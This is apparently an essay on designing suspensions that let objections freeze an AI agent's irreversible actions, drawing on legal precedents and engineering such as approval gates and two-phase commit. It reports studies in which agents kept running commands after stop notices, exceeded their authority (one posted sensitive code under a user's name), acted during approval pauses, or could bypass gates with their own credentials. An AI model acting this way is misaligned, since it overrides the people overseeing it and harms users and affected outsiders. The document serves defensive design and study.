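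The court did not extend this to every deportation. In *De Souza Ribeiro v France* (2012), a Brazilian man whose family lived in French Guiana asked a French court to stop his removal, and the authorities put him on a plane about 50 minutes later. He complained of being separated from his family, not of danger in Brazil. The court decided that such an appeal does not need to suspend removal automatically, presumably because a family can be reunited later. It still ruled against France because nobody had seriously examined his case before he was removed.

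So whether an objection suspends the action automatically depends on what the objector stands to lose, and the objector needs only an arguable case to get the suspension. This is close to the formula, in which a very large loss lowers the threshold almost to zero.

Under the EU's new asylum procedure rules, which apply from June 2026, some rejected applicants have no automatic right to stay during an appeal, including many whose claims the authorities consider manifestly unfounded. They can ask a court for permission to stay, however, and the government generally cannot remove them until the court answers. As in the Tesla case, a short freeze gives a judge time to decide whether a longer one is needed. An agent's operator could similarly let any objection from an eligible person hold an irreversible action for an hour, during which whoever is on duty would decide whether the objection deserves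 a full investigation.

### Restricting the use of personal data

European data-protection law comes closest to governing what software does with information. Under Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can object to an organisation using their data for a public task or for its own "legitimate interests", if their reasons relate to their own situation. The organisation must then stop unless it needs the data for legal claims or can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests.

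That leaves the time while the organisation is deciding. Article 18(1)(d) lets the person demand a restriction during this period. The organisation may go on storing the data but may not otherwise use them, except:

- with the person's consent
- for legal claims
- to protect the rights of somebody else
- for an important public interest

Suppose a shop's AI agent is about to send a customer's purchase history to another company, and the shop relies on its legitimate interests as its legal basis. If the customer objects and asks for a restriction, the agent must not send the data until the shop has weighed the objection. The regulation's introductory text suggests ways to restrict the data, such as moving it to another system or blocking users' access to it. The shop must also tell the customer before it lifts the restriction.

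Other parts of Article 18 can also suspend a deletion. A customer who needs recorded phone calls for a lawsuit can require the company to keep them even after the company no longer needs them.

The GDPR is weaker than the other laws in two ways. First, the organisation that wants to use the data initially decides whether the objection is right, and a person who disagrees has to go to a regulator or a court. Second, the organisation normally has up to a month to respond to a request. It should act sooner if it can, but an agent may need only a second to send the file.

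### Who has to ask

The laws differ most in what somebody has to do to change the default:

| Law | Trigger | What stops | Main exceptions | Who has to act next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Procurement Act | A supplier's claim, with notice to the authority, during the standstill | Signing the contract | Contracts with no standstill, such as some extremely urgent ones | The authority, by asking a judge to lift the suspension |
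| US bid protests | A protest that GAO passes on in time | The award or the winner's work | A written override by the agency | The agency, by overriding; the protester then has to sue |
| German section 80 | An objection or lawsuit, usually within a month | Enforcing the order | Taxes, urgent police measures, listed cases and orders declared immediately enforceable | The authority, by declaring the order enforceable; the objector then has to ask a court |
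| European human rights law | An appeal with an arguable claim of torture or similar harm | Deportation | None for this kind of harm | The government has to wait for the ruling |
| GDPR Article 18(1)(d) | An objection and a request for restriction | Most uses except storage | Consent, legal claims, other people's rights and important public interests | The organisation, by showing that its grounds outweigh the person's |

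In every row, the objector has a personal stake in the act. A taxpayer who dislikes a contract cannot suspend it under the UK Act, and a stranger cannot restrict the use of somebody else's data. The laws also cover fairly narrow classes of act, except in Germany, where the rule is broad and legislators have had to add exceptions for taxes, building permits and much else. A designer who let any objection suspend any action would probably have to add similar exceptions.

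Whichever side has to apply is harmed by its own delay. The Cardiff contract stayed frozen for two months before the authorities applied to lift the suspension, partly because the case was waiting for a transfer between courts. ATP missed a five-day limit and lost any real chance of the contract. With an AI agent, the operator usually has the logs, the staff and a reason to resume the action, while an affected outsider may have only an email address. It therefore makes sense to put the burden of applying on the operator, as the UK Act does with public authorities.

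The American override is faster, which matters when delay could do harm. But the official who signs it works for the agency that wants the contract. An operator that needs a similar emergency power could give it to a named person outside the team that set the agent's task, and require written reasons before the action runs.

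## Making a freeze hold in software

A reliable freeze has to work even if the model does not comply with it. A British hospital that receives notice of a bidder's claim will normally obey the law and leave the contract unsigned, but an AI agent can acknowledge an objection and carry on anyway. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that when Yue later asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction to wait, the agent replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it".

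### Asking a model to stop

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents the routine job of checking a server's disk space, memory and load. After the first or second command, a notice told the agent that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the 40 runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any run. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the output. When it was in the conversation, they mentioned it every time but still ran the remaining commands.

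Both models are old, and results vary a good deal by model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice appeared in the output. Agents also responded better to a notice they saw before starting work. Four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, turned back in 66 of 80 runs when the server displayed a notice at login that automated access was prohibited. A request to stop halfway competes with the agent's effort to finish the task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports a similar problem on websites, where agents often continued on their old assumptions after a user had revised or withdrawn a request.

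Munirathinam then moved the stop out of the model and into the program that carried out its commands. The program scanned each result for the notice and ended the run as soon as it found one. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas the models stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120, and 20 of those were Gemini's. A model cannot do anything once the program stops carrying out its commands, so the perfect score is expected, but it shows that a freeze has to operate in that program.

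Instructions about what an agent may do have the same weakness. News reports that agents exceed their authority about one time in five are based on *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent is not supposed to post there, but in one run it posted sensitive code under the user's name. The agent could finish every task without exceeding its authority, but nothing in the software prevented it from overstepping.

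Four models completed the tasks in three agent programs, at low and high reasoning effort. They exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. More reasoning made no overall difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). The tasks came from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate in ordinary use may well be lower, but the researchers counted only the oversteps they had listed in advance.

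A simulated user was available throughout and would refuse any unauthorised action the agent proposed. Agents consulted this user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, the agent program and the type of task, but it may arise because agents ask more often when the limits are clearer.

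### What a pause has to guarantee

Developers usually build agents with a framework, which is ready-made software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. Many frameworks can pause for approval, cancel a run or limit how long it takes. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, wrote down what a user would expect from these controls:

1. While an approval is pending, no action that the pause is supposed to hold takes effect.
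2. An action that somebody rejects never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the user sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more from it takes effect.

Under what Khan calls the barrier contract, no action takes effect during a pause. No framework had formally promised this, but their documentation gives the impression that they had. An action "takes effect" at its commit point, so a framework can keep planning or preparing an email during a pause without breaking the contract.

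None of the six frameworks that Khan tested kept to all of it. The table shows whether each fault occurred in at least one setup:

| Framework | Acts during a pause | Repeats an action after resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
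| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no pause before acting | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

The problem in the first column is the most serious. Suppose an agent decides, in a single step, to close a customer's account and email the customer a confirmation. The user has to approve the closure, so the framework pauses that branch, but the email is on a parallel branch and goes out while the user is still reading the request. If the user says no, the customer has already received a false confirmation.

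Responding faster would not help the user, because the parallel action finishes within the same step that starts the pause. In one demonstration, a message reached an outside address 512 milliseconds before the rejection, but that gap was the reaction time programmed into the test.

Khan tested whether real models would trigger this fault by running four of them through LangGraph, 300 times each. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. Whenever a model requested the consequential action alongside another call, LangGraph carried it out before the user had decided.

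Khan wrote the tasks to bring out the problem, and these models are no longer current. In ordinary customer-service tasks, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches of calls that contained a change also contained a lookup, although 9 of GPT-4o's 52 such batches contained several changes. But this tendency depends on the task. When GPT-4o had to make two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs.

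### A gate outside the framework

A framework could fix the leak by running consequential actions one at a time, but it would lose the speed of parallel work. Khan's alternative is a separate program called SoundGate. Each tool must submit its action to SoundGate and wait for release before performing it. The framework can still run its branches in parallel because an action that arrives early waits at the gate.

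With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. The gate also blocked the faults Khan found in each of the six frameworks. To check that it did not disrupt ordinary work, Khan ran 20 customer-service conversations in which the gate approved every change immediately. All 20 changes went through, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

The gate protects nothing if the agent can go around it. The PocketOS agent, for example, could have used its token to call Railway directly. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that only the gate hold the credentials for an irreversible action, though its evidence comes from reconstructing past decisions, not from running the system live. Khan also used the operating system to block the tools from every network address except the gate's. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool then fails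 with an error instead of acting unchecked.

Even a small gate is easy to get wrong. Khan's random tests found that an early version could release the same action twice. If a framework resubmitted a held action, now marked as not needing approval, the gate released it but left the old request on its list, so a later approval of that request would have released the action again.

### Lost approvals and ignored rejections

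A framework can also stop too much. If the decision-maker overrules a mistaken objection but the software then loses the action, the objection has effectively cancelled it. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, therefore tested both whether rejected work stopped and whether approved work was completed. They gave opposite answers to the same request and checked the resulting records rather than the agent's report.

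The models themselves carried out none of 300 rejected actions and left only seven of 300 approved ones unfinished. In some of those seven, the model asked for approval again, which was reasonable in at least one case because it had found a price difference.

Some frameworks also lost approved work. When a user approved two cancellations in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks with each of the three models, but not when the user answered the requests separately. A later release of CrewAI than the one Khan tested could pause a workflow for a decision, but lost 336 of 672 approved actions when it resumed. It still had the approvals on record but had not rescheduled the steps. It did stop all 672 rejected actions. These runs repeated 42 tasks under many conditions, so the 50% loss rate is not an estimate of how often users would lose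 work.

Some workflows shared publicly by users of n8n, a tool for connecting apps, had the opposite fault. Of the 59 that Deng and colleagues could compare, four carried out the protected action after the user clicked "Reject". Three never checked the user's answer, and one of those published a post on social media. The fourth followed its rejection path but then recorded the request as "Approved".

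An operator can test a freeze the same way before relying on it. Someone objects to a harmless test action, and the decision-maker upholds the objection in the first run and overrules it in the second. The action should be absent from the records after the first run and appear exactly once after the second.

### From submission to release

Khan built the gate for approvals, but it needs only a few changes to handle objections:

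1. **Submit.** The tool sends the gate the exact command, its target and a key that identifies the action, such as "refund for order 4172". The gate refuses the action if it has already released or cancelled that key, or if somebody has shut down the run.
2. **Hold.** The gate stores the action, notifies the people who may object and starts the waiting period. If nobody objects in time, the action goes to step 5.
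3. **Record the objection.** The gate checks that the objector is eligible, saves the objection with its reason and the action's key, and marks the action as frozen. The end of the waiting period no longer releases it.
4. **Decide.** The decision-maker upholds or overrules the objection. The gate verifies who sent the decision and ties it to that one action.
5. **Recheck.** Just before release, the gate checks that the action is unchanged, that the agent still has the authority for it and that any conditions still hold. If something important has changed, the action goes back to the decision-maker.
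6. **Release once or cancel.** The gate saves the outcome before acting on it. After a release it refuses any repeat of the same key, and after a cancellation it refuses the action for good.

An objection may arrive just as the waiting period ends, so the gate has to process one event at a time. The action freezes if the gate records the objection before the release. Otherwise, the objection is too late. Khan checked a model of the gate's logic against every possible order of events for small numbers of runs and actions, and the model never broke the contract. The software could still differ from the model, so Khan also compared the two over 12 million random operations and found no difference.

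The key has to stay the same when a framework repeats a step. If the agent generates a new key for each attempt, the gate will treat a repeated refund attempt as a new request. Basing the key on the order number avoids this, though two refunds owed on the same order will then need distinct keys.

The recheck matters more after a freeze than after an ordinary approval because more can change over several days than in a few seconds. Deng and colleagues tested a framework called Agno by having a user approve a bank transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then used up part of the reserve, but Agno still made the transfer in every such run. In another test, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one, but the first transfer went through before the framework processed the change.

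*Cordon* requires an action to be valid under the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the current policy before the software releases it. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each decision carries a digital fingerprint of what the reviewer approved, so the gate can detect any later change to it. The fingerprint cannot detect changes in the outside world, such as a payment that empties the account, so the gate also has to look up the balance.

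"Release once" is hard to guarantee if the connection fails. If the gate releases a payment and the bank never replies, trying again may pay twice, but not trying again may leave the payment unmade. Bindschaedler and colleagues would have the gate try again with the same key, so that the bank can recognise the repeat. This works only if the bank's system supports such keys. If it doesn't, someone should check the account before anyone resends the payment.

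### Staging, delaying and blocking

While an action is frozen, the agent may need its result. How far the agent can continue depends on the action. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, distinguish three cases in a security system they built for agents:

| Pending action | What the software does | What the agent does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a file | Stages it, by making the change in a copy that only the agent sees | Works with the changed copy |
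| Sending a message, or another request whose answer the agent doesn't need | Delays it, by holding the request and returning a stand-in answer | Continues with other work |
| Fetching a web page, or another request whose answer the agent needs | Blocks it until somebody decides | Waits, at least on that branch |

The same kind of command can fall into different rows. An agent that pays an invoice as its last step can finish and leave the payment pending, but one that needs the payment's confirmation number to complete a booking has to stop. An operator can stage changes only in systems it can copy, so it would have to delay a deletion on Railway instead.

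The stand-in answer that the software gives the agent while holding an action should be truthful, like the receipt in Mohammadi and colleagues' booking example. If the software returns "sent" for an email it is holding, the agent may wrongly tell the user that the customer has been informed.

When the decision-maker cancels a staged change, the software discards the copy and everything the agent built on it, but it cannot make the agent forget that work. Hempel and colleagues therefore send the agent a notice that lists the actions that did not happen and tells it to continue with the rest of the task. Without this notice, the agent might waste time looking for a file that no longer exists.

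Continuing provisionally gets harder with each additional hold. In security tests on open-ended tasks, agents that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual performance, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Later steps often depended on the held actions. If several actions are likely to meet objections, it may be better to ask about them together before the agent starts.

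### Suspending only the branches that depend on it

A freeze should leave unrelated work running, but existing pauses do not draw this line well. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval pause, and recorded which of the other actions ran before the decision:

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the pause, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
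| Parallel to the pause, but in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the pause, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The behavior in the last row is correct because those actions come after the one awaiting approval. But whether a parallel action ran depended only on the framework's schedule. The framework would have sent a confirmation email scheduled in the same step as the pending action, but held an unrelated report scheduled one step later.

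A gate can hold a single action and leave everything else running. The operator then has to decide which other actions to hold with it. Take the earlier example of the old customer database, where a colleague objects to the deletion because some records never arrived in the new system. Suppose the agent also has four other actions planned:

- It wants to email the staff that the old system is gone. The email should wait, because it will be false if the decision-maker cancels the deletion.
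- It wants to end the rental of the server that holds the old database. This should wait too, because it would destroy the data by another route.
- It wants to send customers their annual statements from the new system. This doesn't depend on the deletion at all, but it depends on the fact in dispute, since customers with missing records would get wrong statements.
- It wants to order office supplies, which can go ahead.

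Software can easily find some of these links, such as when two commands name the same server or one uses the other's output. The link between the statements and the objection is harder to find because it depends on what the colleague said. The agent could list the dependencies itself, but it might leave one out, particularly if it is trying to finish quickly. Hempel and colleagues take a more cautious approach. Once their software holds one action, it groups the effects that follow with that action and decides on them together. This delays some independent work. The prototype can also keep only one such group open, so a second action that needs holding forces a decision on the first.

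A reasonable compromise is to let the agent add actions to the frozen group but not remove them. The software would add any action with the same target or data, and the objector or decision-maker could add others. Only a person could release an action from the group early.

Letting other branches continue also carries a risk. Khan points out that a hold stops actions but not reading, so those branches may base their plans on information that the decision will change. Holding their consequential actions for a recheck prevents most of the harm, but the planning may still be wasted.

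### Where work can safely stop

An action often consists of several steps that belong together, and freezing it between them can do more harm than either finishing or cancelling it. Database engineers met this problem in the 1970s when they had to change records in several databases at once. Their standard solution is two-phase commit. Suppose a bank wants to move $500 between accounts that are in different databases:

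1. A program called the coordinator asks both databases to prepare. Each one checks that it can make its change, saves the details in case of a crash, locks the account and votes yes or no.
2. If both vote yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and tells both to make the change. If either votes no, it tells both to abandon the transfer.

A database can back out on its own only until it votes yes, because after that the coordinator may already have sent the other database the command to commit. It then has to keep the account locked until it receives the decision. If the coordinator crashes at this point, the lock can last for hours and hold up every other payment from that account.

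Freezing the transfer after the votes would have the same effect as a crash. Freezing it after only one database had made its change would be worse, because $500 would have left the first account without reaching the second. The safe times to stop are before the databases prepare and after both have finished.

An objection can still arrive while the transfer is under way. If the coordinator has not yet decided to commit, it should abandon the transfer, which unlocks both accounts, and return the request to the gate. The transfer is then safely frozen and can start again if the objection fails. If the coordinator has already decided to commit, it should let both databases finish. The objection then becomes a proposal to send the money back, which the gate treats as a new pending action.

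Khan compares the gate to two-phase commit and argues that it avoids the locking problem because an action held at the gate locks nothing and stops no other run. This is true if the action hasn't started. But many services split one action into phases, as when a shop reserves money on a customer's card and collects it later, and the gate can hold each phase separately. If someone objects after the first phase, the customer cannot spend the reserved money, and rejecting the second phase doesn't release it. For a long freeze, the shop should therefore cancel the reservation and make a new one later, even though the new one might fail.

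Most outside services do not take part in two-phase commit. An airline, for example, will not keep a seat locked while it waits for a hotel to vote. The developer therefore has to mark the safe stopping points, which requires knowing which effects have to settle together, as Mohammadi and colleagues say of their own design. A freeze can stop the agent between two such groups of effects but not partway through one.

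| Work in progress | Harmful place to freeze | Safer place |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer between two databases | After the votes, or when only one side has changed | Before preparation, or after both have changed |
| Card payment | After reserving the money, if the freeze may be long | Before reserving it |
| Moving customer records | Halfway through one customer's records | Between customers, if the software knows which system holds each one |
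| Changing a flight | After cancelling the old seat | Before cancelling it |

The earlier advice was to pause a half-finished move of customer records rather than reverse it, but the software should first finish moving the current customer's records, which takes a fraction of a second. A pause does no damage if staff can still find every customer in one system or the other. If it falls halfway through one customer's records, a clerk may see the orders but not the address to send them to.

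If the next safe point comes after an irreversible step, the software should go back to the previous safe point if it can, as with the bank transfer before the decision. If it can't, the developer has put the irreversible step in the wrong place. That step should come last, in a group of its own, with a safe stopping point immediately before it. For the old customer database, the agent should finish the move, check the totals and only then submit the deletion, so that a freeze at that stopping point leaves both copies in place.

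## How a freeze ends

Keeping both copies of the customer records is safe for a while, but the company won't want to pay for two systems forever. Somebody has to decide whether the colleague's objection is right, and the software needs a rule for what to do if nobody decides. Suspensive vetoes are a useful model because others can end the delay by persisting long enough.

### The French king's veto

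The French constitution of 1791 gave Louis XVI two months to accept or refuse each decree of the elected assembly, except those on taxes. If he refused, the decree could become law without him only after the next two assemblies both passed it again in the same terms. Each assembly was supposed to sit for two years, so a veto could delay a decree for about two to almost six years.

In the spring of 1792, soon after France had gone to war, the assembly voted to deport priests who refused an oath of loyalty and to set up a camp of 20,000 provincial guardsmen near Paris. Louis XVI vetoed both decrees in June. Two later assemblies were supposed to settle the matter, so nobody could have overridden him before 1795. On June 20 a crowd broke into his palace and demanded that he withdraw the vetoes, but he refused. On August 10 insurgents stormed the palace. The assembly suspended the king and gave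 the vetoed decrees the force of law, and the two later assemblies never met.

The veto was only one of the reasons the monarchy fell, but a three-year delay was useless in a dispute about defending Paris that summer. People are likely to look for a way around a freeze that lasts much longer than they can leave the problem unresolved.

### The Parliament Acts

Britain's unelected House of Lords could once block any bill from the elected House of Commons. After the Lords rejected the budget of 1909, the Parliament Act 1911 replaced this veto on most bills with a delay of up to two years, which the Parliament Act 1949 cut to one (UK Parliament). The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* sets out what has to happen before an ordinary bill can become law without the Lords:

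1. The Commons passes the bill in two successive sessions of parliament, and the Lords reject it both times. Failing to finish with the bill counts as rejecting it.
2. At least a year passes between the Commons' first vote on the bill's principle and its final vote in the second session.
3. The Lords receive the bill at least a month before the end of each session.
4. The bill stays the same, apart from changes that the passage of time requires or that reflect the Lords' own amendments.
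5. The Speaker, who chairs the Commons, certifies that all this has happened.

In practice the delay is at least 13 months. For bills that deal only with taxes and spending, it is one month.

Only seven bills have become law under the procedure for ordinary bills. One was the Hunting Act 2004, which banned most hunting of wild mammals with dogs in England and Wales. The Lords' resistance gave hunters about another year but did not weaken the ban. The Commons had offered to postpone it until July 2006, but the Lords did not accept, and the ban took effect in February 2005.

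A more recent delay ended differently. In 2025 the Commons passed a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales seek medical help to end their lives. It ran out of time in the Lords after a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments (Macdonald 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). An MP reintroduced it, and if the Commons had passed the same bill again, it could have become law under the Parliament Acts without the Lords' consent. But in September 2026 MPs rejected it by 286 votes to 270 (Zhu 2026, *Assisted dying bill's defeat is a victory for human dignity*).

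The delay made the Commons decide again, and the small majority had moved to the other side. The vote does not prove the Lords were right, and supporters could reasonably complain that a few peers had used up the time.

### A delay without a clock

In India, a bill passed by a state's elected assembly goes to the governor, whom the country's president appoints. The governor can approve it, return it with comments or send it to the president. The constitution sets no deadline for this choice.

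Between 2020 and 2023, Tamil Nadu's assembly sent Governor R.N. Ravi 12 bills about state universities. Most would have moved powers from the governor to the state government, including the power to appoint vice-chancellors, who run the universities. He therefore had an interest in the bills he was holding up. He didn't act on them until November 2023, after the state had sued. He then refused ten and sent two to the president. The assembly passed the ten again within a week, and he sent those to the president too.

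In April 2025, two judges of India's Supreme Court gave governors one to three months to act on a bill, depending on which action the governor chose. The judges also treated the ten Tamil Nadu bills as approved, using the court's special power to do complete justice in a case (Supreme Court Observer's *Pendency of bills before Tamil Nadu Governor*).

The president then asked the Court for an advisory opinion, and five judges rejected both parts of this approach. The Supreme Court of India's *Assent, Withholding or Reservation of Bills by the Governor and the President* (2025) calls the time limits for governors "erroneous" and holds that judges cannot supply an approval the governor has not given. The constitution's drafters had considered a six-week limit for the president and deleted it. They said so in the text when they wanted silence to count as consent. For example, a money bill passes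 if the upper house of the national parliament does not return it within 14 days.

The opinion does leave one remedy. If a governor's inaction is "prolonged, unexplained and indefinite", a court can order the governor to decide within a reasonable time, but cannot dictate the decision.

The status of the ten bills remained unclear. A lower court had already suspended nine of them, and NDTV reported that the opinion was likely to prolong the uncertainty. Meanwhile, according to The Wire, 14 state universities had no regular vice-chancellor, and one had been without a vice-chancellor for more than three years. A critique in Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the opinion in effect gives the central government a veto over state laws.

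The judges had a good constitutional reason not to invent a deadline, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent's designer, who can set one from the start. "Within a reasonable time" is also a poor rule for software, which has no way to determine when a reasonable time has passed.

### How long a freeze should last

A freeze should continue as long as another day of checking saves more on average than it costs. In the earlier example of a deletion that might lose $72,000, going ahead without an answer costs $7,200 on average. Another day of checking that costs $1,000 is therefore worthwhile only if it has at least a 14% chance of producing the answer. If most checks finish within two days and the rest tend to take weeks, the company should set the limit at two days, even though it will sometimes have to decide without an answer.

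Different classes of action need different time limits. GAO has 100 days to decide a bid protest, but an agent's payment may be due within hours. The decision-maker could extend the deadline once, for a stated reason such as "the auditors reply on Thursday", but an unlimited power to extend would recreate the Indian problem.

### Who may lift it

The objector should be able to end the freeze by withdrawing the objection. The gate should then notify the other people who could have objected and give them a short time to respond, because some may have kept quiet when they saw that a colleague had already objected. But an objection should only delay the action, and an objector who also judges the objection, with no deadline, could block the action permanently.

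The operator, by contrast, usually wants the action to go ahead. The Parliament Acts offer a compromise, in which the Commons gets the last word on its own bill but must first wait and pass it again. This could work when an action mainly affects the operator's own property. If a colleague objects to deleting a team's old drafts, the team's manager could hear the reasons, wait two days and delete the drafts anyway. The delay would not protect an outsider, such as a customer whose medical records the agent is about to disclose, because the same harm would happen two days later. In that case, the decision should go to somebody who did not set the task and does not report to the person who did.

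The Acts also contain an exception worth copying. The Commons cannot use them to extend a parliament beyond five years, so it cannot postpone its own election without the Lords' consent. Likewise, an operator should not be able to overrule an objection on its own if the pending action would switch off a monitor or remove someone's right to object.

Any change to the freeze's time limit should apply only to later objections. Otherwise, an operator could avoid the wait by shortening the freeze while an objection is pending. The Commons did something similar with the 1949 Act, using the 1911 procedure to override the Lords and shorten the delay that the procedure imposed. Some constitutional lawyers doubted that this was legal (House of Lords Library), but the courts upheld it in 2005.

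A user who freezes their own agent can simply unfreeze it. The agent should never be able to lift a freeze, whoever imposed it.

### If nobody decides

When the deadline passes without a decision, the software can let the action proceed, cancel it or pass it to someone else. As before, let p be the chance that the objection is right, L the loss from a bad action and V the loss from cancelling a good one. The average loss is p × L if the action proceeds and (1 − p) × V if it is cancelled. The table uses p = 0.3 for every objection.

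| Pending action | L | V | Average cost of proceeding | Average cost of cancelling | Best expiry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing an appeal that may contain an outdated figure | $5,000 | $200,000 | $1,500 | $140,000 | Proceed |
| Sending patient records to a new address | $300,000 | $100 | $90,000 | $70 | Cancel |
| Paying a house deposit to a disputed account | $60,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 | $21,000 | Pass upward |

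The appeal should proceed because the lawyer can correct a figure next week but cannot file after the deadline. The records should not be sent yet, because the agent can simply propose sending them again once somebody has confirmed the address. The deposit is a harder case because the money is lost if it goes to the wrong account, but the house may be lost if the deposit isn't paid. A manager who could find the right answer in time would save $18,000 on average compared with the better of the two automatic rules, so it is well worth contacting one outside working hours.

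Passing a decision upward only helps if the next person also has a deadline. When Ravi sent bills to India's president, neither his office nor the president's had a time limit. The last person in the chain therefore needs a deadline after which the action is automatically either cancelled or allowed to proceed. For the deposit, the rule would be to proceed, though the case for that is only slightly stronger than the case for cancelling.

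The expiry rule also determines who benefits when the decision-maker doesn't rule on an objection. Merger law can let a deal go ahead if the authority doesn't respond, because the authority doesn't work for the companies. An agent's operator often employs the decision-maker, so if the action proceeds by default, the operator can defeat an objection by ignoring it. If the action is cancelled by default, the objector gains whenever the decision-maker is too overworked to respond. Cancelling is probably the safer default for most irreversible actions, with exceptions the operator lists in advance for actions like the appeal.

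### A hold that never turns into permission

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, take a stricter view. Their "agentic living lab" is a design for testing agents that act for people and organisations, with real people involved in setting and checking the tests. Before an agent's action can run, software checks conditions such as the agent's authority, its budget and the evidence it needs. Each condition passes, fails or is unknown, and together they produce one of four results:

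- **Deny**, if any required condition fails.
- **Escalate**, if none fails but an unknown one needs a decision by somebody with authority.
- **Hold**, if the only unknown conditions are ones that waiting could settle.
- **Allow**, if every required condition passes.

A hold has to record what is missing, an event that will reopen the decision, and a deadline. It also has to name one of three outcomes for when the deadline passes, none of which lets the action run: denial, escalation or "unresolved", which records the action as undecided and not carried out.

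Suppose an AI travel agent tries to buy a nonrefundable ticket that costs more than the traveller has authorised it to spend. Software holds the purchase until the airline confirms that the seat is wheelchair-accessible, and refers the price to the traveller for approval. If the airline confirms on Tuesday, the software checks every condition again before allowing the purchase. If the traveller withdrew the agent's authority on Monday, the software denies the purchase even though the confirmation has arrived. The traveller's approval of the price would also trigger a fresh check rather than automatically allow the purchase.

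After a result of "allow", the software must still reserve anything that other actions might use up, such as money from a shared budget, before the action is released. If the reservation fails, the action goes back on hold.

These rules are a proposal. The travel and factory cases in the paper are invented, and the accompanying software tests only some of the decisions, not a complete system. The rules are stricter than the expiry rules above because they hold an action when a required condition is still unknown, and time alone does not give an agent authority it lacks. The agent filing the appeal already has authority, and somebody has merely questioned a figure. Letting that action proceed after the deadline is compatible with first rechecking the agent's authority.

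### Why an old approval may not fit

The French constitution required later assemblies to pass the same decree "in the same terms", and the Parliament Acts require essentially the same bill. Otherwise, a majority could wait out the delay with one proposal and then pass a different one that nobody had a chance to oppose. Similarly, India's Supreme Court lets a governor send a bill to the president after the assembly has passed it again, because the assembly may have added something new.

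An agent's command can stay the same while its effect changes. Suppose the decision-maker overrules the colleague's objection on Monday because the missing customer records have turned up in the new system. The deletion is due on Wednesday, but on Tuesday the new system fails and staff spend the afternoon entering orders in the old one. The command would still delete the same database, but doing so would now destroy Tuesday's orders. The decision-maker was right about the records that existed on Monday, but nobody has considered the new ones.

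The decision-maker should therefore write down the facts that the approval depends on, such as "nobody has added data to the old system since the move", so that the gate can include them in its recheck before release. The approval should also have its own expiry date, because the decision-maker cannot predict everything that might change.

Not every change should send the action back. The Parliament Acts allow changes that are needed only because time has passed, and an agent should similarly be free to update the date on a payment. A new recipient or a larger amount needs a new decision. If every small change restarted the process, an approved action might never run. (Limits on repeated freezes come up later.)

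### Emergency overrides

Sometimes waiting for the decision would do serious harm. A food company's agent is about to email customers that a batch of biscuits may contain peanuts that are not on the label. A marketing manager objects that the batch number looks wrong, which freezes the email, and the person who decides on objections is on a plane. Somebody with an allergy could die that evening. If the email goes out and the batch number is wrong, the company can send a correction in the morning, apologise and replace some biscuits.

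In the earlier formula, D, the harm from delaying a good action, is now so large that the freeze is justified only if the objection is almost certainly right. The quality manager on duty should be able to send the warning. An override is justified when the harm from waiting is likely to happen before anyone can decide and is clearly worse than the harm from a mistaken action. A deadline that everybody knew about last week does not qualify, because somebody could have asked for a quick decision then.

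Whoever uses the override should also look for a smaller step that would prevent the harm. If an intruder is copying customer records from the old database, deleting the database would stop the theft, but so would disconnecting it. Disconnecting it preserves the records the colleague is worried about, so nobody needs to override her objection to the deletion.

The agent should not be able to declare an emergency itself. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle would soon classify many tasks as urgent. Whoever uses the override should have to log in again and record whom they tried to reach. As with overriding the American stay, they should also have to give written reasons and should not be able to delegate the decision.

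Hospitals have a similar arrangement called "breaking the glass". A doctor can open a restricted patient record in an emergency by giving a reason, and the hospital can check the log later. The log deters staff from opening records out of curiosity only if somebody reads it.

Reviewing a decision afterwards protects people less when the action is irreversible. British ministers can make emergency regulations without asking parliament first, but these lapse within seven days of reaching parliament unless both houses approve them. Sending an email or deleting a database can't be reversed this way, so a later review can only compensate people, correct what can still be corrected and make the next misuse less likely.

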